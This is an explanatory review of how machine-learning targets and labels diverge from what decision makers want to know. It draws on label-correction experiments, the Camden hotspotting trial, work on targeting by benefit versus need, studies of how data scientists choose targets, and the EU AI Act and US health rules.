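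The full correction did 5 to 10 points worse when it had to estimate the error rates. The test was favorable, because the method assumes that some people have no risk of the outcome and others are certain to have it, and both were true in the simulation. In every column, the method still beat ignoring treatment with perfect labels. It clearly beat modelling treatment with faulty labels only when all the errors were false negatives, and it did worse in two columns. A developer who has only a rough idea of the error rates, but expects them to be similar, might do better to model treatment without correcting the labels.

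### Two real trials with damaged labels

The team also used data from two real trials. In the first, Oregon held a lottery in 2008 for the chance to enroll in Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. (The paper calls it Medicare, which mainly serves people over 65.) The data covered 12,994 people, and the outcome was whether a doctor diagnosed a chronic condition in the following year. The second trial offered job training to 297 people and compared them with 425 others. The outcome was unemployment.

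To imitate ordinary records, the researchers removed lottery winners with incomes above the poverty line from the Oregon training data. They added 2,490 people from the general population to the job training data. They then flipped some of the untreated people's labels, as in the simulation.

In a real trial, the team could observe only one of each participant's two possible outcomes, so it could not calculate accuracy as before. Instead, it compared the average treatment effect implied by each model with the effect measured in the trial. This is a weaker test, because a model can be right on average and wrong about most individuals.

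Winning the Oregon lottery raised the chance of a diagnosis by 1.5 percentage points, while job training reduced unemployment by 7.7 points. A model that ignores treatment predicts the same outcome with and without it, so its implied treatment effect is about zero. This error is small in Oregon, where treatment had little effect on the label, and much larger in the job training trial.

Models that accounted for treatment but not for the flipped labels gave estimates that varied widely with the error rates. Correcting for both, using known error rates, worked about as well as training on the original labels. Reweighting people by their chance of treatment had added 5 to 7 points of accuracy in the simulation but made no clear difference on these data. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that their neural networks were flexible enough to fit the data without reweighting.

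One anchor is the assumption that some people are certain to have the outcome. It was false in both trials, which made the correction inaccurate. In Oregon, a model trained on the original labels predicted risks of at most 85% without treatment and 81% with it. Someone who assumed that the 85% should have been 100% would conclude that the label missed 15% of cases, even if it missed none, and would raise a correct estimate of 40% to 47%.

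The correction worked well when the researchers used anchors that were true, namely that some people were at almost no risk and that the average risk was known. They could tell good anchors from bad ones only because they had the original, unflipped labels.

### Fairness constraints on a biased label

A fairness constraint may not make up for a faulty label. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, used synthetic data to study different kinds of bias separately and worked out the best possible decisions under various fairness constraints. In some cases, a constraint meant to improve fairness made certain subgroups significantly worse off.

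The billing example shows why the result depends on the label. The group with poor access to doctors has a true risk of 20% and a recorded risk of 14%, while the other group has a true risk of 10% and a recorded risk of 16%. Suppose the groups are the same size and a program has places for 15% of all patients. If the program allocates places in proportion to true risk, 20% of the first group and 10% of the second get one. If it uses recorded risk instead, the shares are 14% and 16%. Requiring equal selection rates gives each group 15%, which removes only a little of the error. A constraint that ties each group's places to its recorded rate would return the shares to 14% and 16%.

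### Need and benefit

All these models predict risk, but when a program has limited places, how much each person would gain from it may matter more. Obermeyer and colleagues noted in their cost audit that care management programs are based on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

Suppose r₀ is a patient's risk of a bad outcome without the program and r₁ is the risk with it. The patient's need, in this sense, is r₀, and the expected benefit is

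r₀ − r₁.

The assumption that higher-risk patients benefit more holds if a program cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it cuts risk by a quarter, a patient at 80% falls to 60%, a drop of 20 percentage points, while a patient at 20% falls to 15%, a drop of 5. The assumption fails if the program can do little for the very ill. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026) compares methods for estimating how a treatment's effect varies between patients, using simulated treatments whose effectiveness rises with initial risk in some cases and falls in others.

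In some cases, predicting need is enough. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Los Angeles program that predicts who will become homeless and offers them cash. If the money almost always prevents homelessness, r₁ is close to zero and the benefit is almost the same as the risk. But a model of risk alone cannot show whether an intervention is that effective.

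### The Camden hotspotting trial

The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, in New Jersey, ran a program for patients who were repeatedly hospitalized. Its staff used daily hospital data to find these patients, an approach called hotspotting. Nurses, social workers and health workers then visited them at home, went with them to medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Researchers including Amy Finkelstein and Joseph Doyle tested the program in a randomized trial of 800 patients (J-PAL, *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*).

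The trial enrolled patients between 2014 and 2017 and assigned about half to the program and half to usual care. Patients in the program received an average of 7.6 home visits. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of them had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of those in usual care. The results rule out a reduction in the readmission rate of more than about 6 percentage points.

Without a control group, the program would have looked effective. Patients in the program were 38 percentage points less likely to be admitted to the hospital in the six months after they joined than in the six months before, but admissions fell by a similar amount in the control group. The trial had selected people at an unusually bad time, and many would have improved anyway, an effect known as regression to the mean.

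Choosing an earlier starting point would have reversed the conclusion, because patients in the program were 29 percentage points more likely to be admitted than in the period from 12 to 18 months before they joined. The same accurate records could make the program look very successful or harmful. The records did not include how these patients would have fared without the program, but the control group provided an estimate of their average outcome.

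The trial included only people with very high needs, so it does not show that needier patients gain less. In earlier trials, similar programs for older and less complex patients reduced readmissions by 15% to 45%. This may not mean that people with somewhat lower needs are easier to help, because those programs also differed in other ways. Only 28% of patients in the Camden program received both a home visit within five days and a doctor's visit within seven, so the care may have come too late for many. According to its title, a later paper listed by J-PAL found that the program improved care coordination.

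In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for the Coalition, looked for patients the program might have helped. They trained a model to predict, from facts known before randomization, which patients would participate actively. They then applied it to both groups so they could compare program patients with similar patients who had not been offered the program.

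Among the fifth of patients most likely to take part, 19% of those in the program returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31% of the controls. This difference was statistically significant, as was the difference at 90 days. The trial's original measure was return to hospital within 180 days, where the rates were 53% and 66% and the difference was not significant.

Whether these patients were the neediest depends on how need is measured. They had fewer earlier admissions than the whole sample (2.0 against 2.7 in six months) and were less likely to be homeless. But more of them had kidney disease (52% against 32%), and chronic lung disease was also more common among them. Ranking people by hospital use would give these patients low priority, while ranking by chronic illness would probably give them high priority.

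This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers did the analysis after they knew the main result and tested several outcomes and cutoffs, and the group contained just 156 people. The model was also trained on the program patients' own participation. If it overfitted to those patients, it would have identified the truly active ones more accurately in the program group than in the control group, which would exaggerate the benefit.

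### Choosing people by estimated benefit

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports a much larger study, which found that targeting people by need could be worse than choosing them at random. It tested text and email reminders to renew financial aid applications in trials that included more than 53,000 students in New York over two years. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

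The researchers asked what would have happened if the colleges could send reminders to only half of the students. Choosing a random half would have produced half of the total gain. Choosing the students least likely to apply without a reminder would have produced less than a third of it, and choosing those with the highest estimated benefit would have produced 68%.

Many students who were unlikely to apply were also unlikely to respond to a text message. Some had already left college, and reminders had less effect on them. The reminders worked best for students who were already fairly close to applying.

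The most successful approach used predictions of need to help estimate benefit, assuming that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number. If that number is 1.35, for example, a student's chance rises from 10% to 13%, from 50% to 57%, or from 90% to 92%, so students in the middle gain most. Choosing half of the students this way captured about 75% of the total gain. The college records were enough to predict who would apply without a reminder, but the trial was needed to learn how that prediction related to benefit.

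*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) made similar comparisons using five trials. These tested cash grants for very poor families in India, job training, a licorice treatment for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller school classes. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more, but the estimates were very uncertain. In the job training trial, risk and benefit were almost unrelated.

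Targeting by estimated benefit clearly beat targeting by risk in only one of the five trials, the one on smaller classes. In the other four, the results were too uncertain to show which was better. Sharma and Wilder conclude that most of these trials had too little data, or the wrong features, to predict who would benefit.

They then simulated a model with much better estimates by letting it use people's actual outcomes. Targeting by benefit now did better in all five trials, and usually still did when they deliberately biased the estimates. This probably exaggerates the advantage. The model ranked people by noisy estimates of their benefit, and the evaluation appears to have used the same estimates to measure how much the chosen people gained. Even a treatment that did nothing could appear to help in such a test, because the people chosen would be those whose estimates happened to be high.

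Trials often have too few participants to estimate differences in benefit between patients. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) notes that researchers usually design trials to measure an average effect. The Camden trial measured its average effect to within about 7 percentage points. If the researchers had divided the patients into two equal groups and compared the effects, the margin of error would have been about 14 points. They would have needed roughly four times as many patients to bring it back to 7.

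Ordinary records cover far more people than randomized trials, but they are less reliable for estimating who will benefit from treatment than for estimating who is in need. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) compared two rules for allocating treatment. One allowed for hidden differences between treated and untreated people, and the other assumed there were none. The rules agreed on who was worst off but not on who would gain most, and they led to different decisions for 25.8% of people. Sharma and Wilder are more optimistic about using imperfect records, but they tested only one kind of bias, which they had created themselves.

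Benefits are also hard to compare when a program offers several kinds of help. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (2026) proposes a ranking method for health programs that measures all benefits against the same alternative, on the same outcome and over the same period. The method also produces a separate need score, which does not determine priority. This score excludes a patient's current care, so that people don't appear needier just because they already receive more services.

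Even accurate estimates of benefit may not change decisions. In a pilot study that Liu and colleagues describe, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended the most effective employment program for each job seeker, but they largely ignored it.

### The case for helping those in greatest need

Some people would give priority to the worst-off even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons for this, but they want institutions to state them openly instead of assuming that the policy is also the most efficient.

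In their example from Cook County, Illinois, the county used risk scores to recommend which defendants should be supervised while awaiting trial. Supervision seemed to reduce missed court dates somewhat more among higher-risk defendants, but its estimated effect was larger for white defendants than for Black defendants at similar risk. Targeting by risk could therefore place Black defendants under supervision that did little for them. Targeting by benefit would supervise more white defendants, which would burden them if supervision meant an electronic tag but help them if it meant extra services.

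Sharma and Wilder estimated how strongly a policymaker would have to favor people at high risk for risk to be a better basis than benefit for choosing whom to help. Where targeting by benefit worked at all, the policymaker would usually have to value a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as highly as the same gain for someone at the 25th. They acknowledge that their estimate does not apply to people who think the most vulnerable have a claim to help regardless of how much they would gain.

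### Are trial outcomes better labels?

No single record contains a person's benefit, because it is the difference between two outcomes and only one of them happens.

A trial can nevertheless produce something that closely resembles a label for benefit. Suppose a university randomly assigns tutors to 50 of 100 students without calculus. Five students with tutors fail, and 20 without tutors fail. The university gives each untutored student who fails a value of 2, each tutored student who fails a value of −2, and everyone else a value of 0. The total is 40 − 10 = 30, or 0.3 per student, which equals the 30-percentage-point difference in failure rates. A model trained to predict these values would learn how much tutoring helps different kinds of students.

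However, a student's value does not measure that student's benefit, and the method works only because each student had a 50% chance of getting a tutor. Suppose the university had instead tutored 90 of the 100 students, with the same failure rates. Then 9 tutored and 4 untutored students would fail, and the total would be 8 − 18 = −10, which would wrongly suggest that tutoring caused failures. The exam records are equally accurate in both cases. Correcting the calculation would require the same reweighting and assumptions as using any other records of past treatment.

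A trial therefore narrows Tal's claim without refuting it. If a hospital wants to know the risk patients would face without a program, the outcomes of a randomly chosen control group are the right labels, and an ordinary model can learn from them. A developer could reasonably call this a better dataset, but it is better because the trial changed who received treatment, not because outcomes were recorded more carefully. Tal's argument still applies in full to records of ordinary practice and, even in a trial, to individual benefit.

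A trial also measures an effect under particular conditions. The control group in Camden received the usual care available there while several other care programs were starting up, so its outcomes don't show how patients would fare with no support, or in a health system that treated everyone equally well. The trial also included only patients who agreed to take part, 809 of the 1,442 whom recruiters considered eligible. In Oregon, only about 30% of lottery winners enrolled, so the trial most directly measured the effect of being offered insurance.

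Random assignment does not remove proxy bias either. Oregon's health insurance lottery increased diagnoses of chronic illness, most likely because people with insurance see doctors more often. Someone who treated diagnosis as a perfect measure of illness would conclude that insurance makes people ill. To separate the effect on health from the effect on diagnosis, the researchers would need to examine lottery winners and losers in the same way.

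### When a trial is possible

Trials are easiest to justify when there are too few places for everyone, because a lottery may then be as fair as any other way of choosing. They are harder to justify when staff already believe they know who needs help most. Sharma and Wilder note that policymakers who consider an experiment unethical may prefer to use an existing measure of need. Trials also take time and money. Enrolling 800 patients in Camden took more than three years, and that was still too few to show reliably which of them benefited.

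Some designs eventually give everyone the program. The Dutch *Hotspotters Project* plans to test a 12-month program for patients who have problems in several areas of life and often need urgent care. It uses a stepped design, in which groups of patients start the program at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. This works when a delay is acceptable, but it gives no long-term comparison because no group stays without the program.

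No such design would make it acceptable to send pneumonia patients with asthma home at random, or to ignore randomly chosen reports of child abuse. A hospital or agency could randomize only borderline cases, where staff are unsure what to do. The results would be most reliable for those cases, and applying them to patients whom doctors always admit would again require assumptions the trial had not tested.

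## How practitioners choose targets and what rules ask of them

Developers will replace a label or correct for past treatment only if somebody notices that the label differs from the target. Whether anyone notices depends partly on how the developers chose the target.

### Making do with the data at hand

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each in late 2023. Participants first described how they had chosen a target in an earlier project. They then worked on an invented case where they had to pick a recorded outcome to stand for patients' "medical acuity" or for students being "academically at-risk". Partway through, the interviewers showed them how well a model could predict each outcome.

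According to measurement theory, researchers should define a concept, design a measure and then collect data. The participants mostly started instead with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. The study's researchers call this bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of the materials at hand.

Participants balanced five criteria. They wanted a target that measured the intended concept, that a model could predict well, and that was simple to explain and maintain. They also considered whether other schools or clinics would have the same data, and what the work would cost. They were more willing to compromise on how well the target measured the concept than on how well a model could predict it. One participant used a minimum AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. The researchers suggest that people compromise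 less on prediction because it can be measured with a single number.

When a target fell short, participants changed it in one of five ways.

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target or measure from earlier work | An essay-scoring team adopted the usual accuracy measure, and its model almost never gave the top score |
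| Composing | Combines several outcomes | One participant defined "work ethic" as the gap between students' grades and the grades their test scores predicted |
| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Heart complications of diabetes were hard to predict, so a participant switched to kidney function |
| Bridging | Predicts a cheap stand-in and checks it against a better measure | A team estimated reading ability from an early lesson in its software and compared the results with the few test scores it had |
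| Refining | Adjusts the definition of an outcome | A participant and a vet revised the definition of an animal disease 20 to 30 times, and accepted 10% wrong labels |

Bridging is the safest of these because it includes a separate check on the target. Swapping is riskier because a higher AUC after a swap may mean only that the new label is more closely related to the model's inputs. The kidney outcome was easier to predict partly because the inputs included biomarkers closely related to its definition. The participant accepted this in a project meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.

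The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and relied on the participants' memories of past projects. The study is good evidence that data scientists make these trade-offs, but not of how often they do.

### How much the choice changes

A developer who combines several outcomes also has to decide how much each one counts. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, a tool that helps prioritize homeless people for housing, adds up three predictions for the next 12 months: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. Weighting these outcomes differently could change who gets the highest priority.

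Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measured this effect on the synthetic data from the health cost audit. They trained models on the audit's three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions), then combined the predictions using every possible set of weights. More than half of the patients in the top 10% by combined score were the same whatever the weights, and the rest depended on the weights chosen.

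The team compared this with a more familiar source of arbitrariness, the choice between models that predict one target almost equally well. Switching between such models could change the result for slightly over 2% of patients when the target was total cost, and for just over 1% when it was chronic conditions. Changing the weights on the three targets could change the result for nearly 5%.

These percentages are not directly comparable because, according to the paper's formulas, the smaller figures are shares of the patients selected, while the 5% is a share of all patients. In a program with 30 places for 1,000 patients, 2% of those selected is less than one person, and 5% of all patients is 50 people. If the team followed its formulas, the choice of target matters much more than it appears from the percentages.

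Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the mix of labels that would select the most Black patients. The best mix put 95% of the weight on chronic conditions and 5% on total cost, which is almost the same as using chronic conditions alone. In these data, nearly all of the gain came from choosing a better label rather than from mixing labels.

They suggest that a decision is easier to justify if it stays the same under every set of weights. This is a fair answer to someone who calls the decision arbitrary, but it doesn't show the decision is right. All three outcomes come from records of the same care, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may miss out under every set of weights.

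### Fast feedback and easy targets

Software can now train a simple model in seconds, so a developer can try many targets in an afternoon. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how people choose targets when feedback is this fast.

The researchers recruited 48 students who had taken at least a machine-learning course or tutorial. The students had to build a target for a model that would identify people whose academic performance, or mental health, had suffered because of COVID-19. They could use one of ten yes-or-no outcomes from a survey of college students or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. The researchers had picked outcomes that forced a trade-off between relevance and ease of prediction.

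The software had four versions, and each student used two, so 24 students used each version. All four trained a model on request and displayed its sensitivity. One made no recommendations, and another recommended the targets with the highest sensitivity. A third recommended the most relevant targets, using a language model to score how closely each target's wording matched the goal. The fourth showed both scores and listed first the targets that no other target beat on both.

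The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

| Comparison | Relevance of the chosen target | Sensitivity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance recommendations, against none | 1.14 higher | Lower (no g given) |
| Both scores, against no recommendations | 1.16 higher | 0.84 lower |
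| Relevance recommendations, against sensitivity recommendations | 1.33 higher | 0.84 lower |
| Both scores, against sensitivity recommendations | 1.34 higher | 1.13 lower |

Students who saw a relevance score chose much more relevant targets and gave up some sensitivity. Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards ones that were easier to predict. They didn't seem to notice the drift. Students rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average, whichever version they had used.

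Seeing a performance figure was enough to produce the drift, even without recommendations. It is unknown whether the feedback also had to be fast, because every version gave fast feedback. Guo and colleagues suspect that slower feedback would keep people closer to the relevant targets.

One weakness is that the relevance score the software displayed was also the researchers' measure of success, so students could do well just by following it. The team checked this by building a second measure from the students' own judgments of which targets were more relevant, and found the same pattern. Sensitivity alone is also a poor guide, because a model that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%. The researchers accept that experts, who have a clearer idea of what makes a model useful, might be less drawn to it.

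### The conditions that nobody stated

All three studies are mainly about choosing among outcomes already in the data. None examined whether teams state the conditions under which they define a target, such as which treatment the patient receives. If teams leave these conditions out, nobody can see a same-kind gap.

The closest case in the interviews is a model for finding patients at risk of celiac disease. It predicted test results well, but the data scientist then realized that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team couldn't solve this problem and dropped the project. The data scientist later learned of case-control methods, which might have saved it. The gap here was between two groups of patients rather than two treatments, but asking how the records came about would also expose a same-kind gap.

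Another participant rejected length of stay in the emergency department as a measure of illness because it also depends on staffing and crowding. That is a good reason to look for another outcome. One could also keep the outcome and estimate how long each patient would have stayed with normal staffing, but Guerdan and colleagues do not report anyone doing this.

The experiment had a same-kind gap that the paper doesn't discuss. Whether COVID-19 harmed a student's academic performance depends on how the student would have done without the pandemic, and no survey taken during the pandemic records that. For example, a student who feels angry in class may have felt the same the year before.

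A relevance score based on wording would not reveal this sort of problem. It would probably rate "patient died of pneumonia" as an excellent match for "risk of dying of pneumonia", although the recorded deaths are a poor guide to who can safely go home.

### A procedure for specifying a target

Tal advises developers and decision makers to say what has to "remain equal" in the scenario they care about, and then to test hypotheses about how that scenario differs from the actual one. Together with Tal's advice on reporting accuracy, this gives a procedure with four steps:

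1. State the target and its conditions, including who the prediction is about, what treatment they receive and when the outcome counts.
2. List how the conditions in the records differed from these.
3. Test how much each difference changed the outcome.
4. Report accuracy against the target, with the uncertainty that remains after the tests.

Suppose a hospital wants to decide which pneumonia patients can stay at home. It could define the target as the probability that a patient would die within 30 days if doctors sent them home with antibiotics and saw them again two days later.

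In the main dataset of the 1990s pneumonia project, every patient was in hospital, some of those with asthma probably had intensive care, and the label missed deaths after discharge. Treatment has also changed since 1988. If asthmatics sought help earlier than other patients, they would presumably still do so under a new admissions policy, so this would not be another mismatch between the data and the admissions decision.

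The hospital can test some of these differences. Death certificates would show who died after discharge, and ward records would show who had intensive care. Records from hospitals that sent more asthmatics home would help show what happens to those patients. No record fully explains why a doctor admitted one patient and not another, so some uncertainty will remain.

The following figures are invented. Several hospitals pool their records of 10,000 asthmatics with mild pneumonia. Doctors sent 2,000 of them home, of whom 20 (1%) died, and admitted 8,000, of whom 40 (0.5%) died. A model trained on all the records estimates their risk of death at 0.6%. This is below the roughly 1% that the original project's doctors would accept among low-risk patients, so its estimate seems to support sending asthmatics home.

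But the admitted patients were probably more ill. Suppose the doctors judge that, at home, these patients would have died at between one and four times the rate of those who did go home. The lowest estimate for the whole group is then 1%, and the highest is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.4%.

The hospitals would report that the risk at home is between 1% and 3.4%, so the model's figure is too low by 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. They should add a margin for chance, since only 20 patients died at home. Though wide, this range is enough to show that the records don't support sending these patients home as a group.

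Many projects could stop after the second step. An insurer forecasting next year's claims, for example, may list only a few differences, all unimportant.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act includes a duty that resembles the first step. Developers of high-risk AI systems must state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. They must also examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

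These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, citing late technical standards among its reasons. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

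Article 10 applies to proxies, at least in principle. A developer who predicts cost to find ill patients would have to write down that cost is supposed to measure illness, and an auditor could then ask for evidence. The resulting racial gap would also be the kind of bias the developer has to look for.

It is much less clear that Article 10 covers same-kind gaps. The developer of a pneumonia model could truthfully write that the data represent deaths among patients admitted to 78 hospitals. That would answer Tal's question about what the labels are supposed to reflect, but not the further question of how this differs from what doctors want to know. A stricter regulator could argue that deaths in hospital are unsuitable data for deciding whom to send home, because the Act requires data to suit the system's intended purpose. But Article 10 does not mention outcomes under a different treatment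 or decision.

Technical standards may determine how much detail developers must give. Under the Act, a system that meets the official standard for a requirement is presumed to comply with that requirement. The European Commission asked for standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticizes the law for not defining how to detect and reduce bias in practice. The remaining standards could still require developers to name the treatment or decision under which they define the target.

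The 2026 regulation makes some proxies easier to find. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new regulation extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. A hospital could use it to check whether patients with the same score are equally ill across ethnic groups, as in the cost audit. However, the hospital could not learn from ethnicity data how asthmatics would fare at home.

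### The US rule on patient care decision tools

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. As issued, the rule prohibited these programs from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper checklists as well as software. It also required them, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

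The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, but both proxy bias and the same-kind gap arise from what a model predicts. A hospital would have had to identify the cost algorithm because the algorithm used age and sex. Race was not an input, however, and the duty would have given the hospital no particular reason to question cost as the label. The general ban on discrimination could cover the racial bias once somebody had found it.

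The pneumonia models also used age, and asthma can count as a disability, so a hospital might have had to review such a model. A careful reviewer might then have asked why asthma lowered the predicted risk, but the rule did not require anyone to ask how the patients would have done at home.
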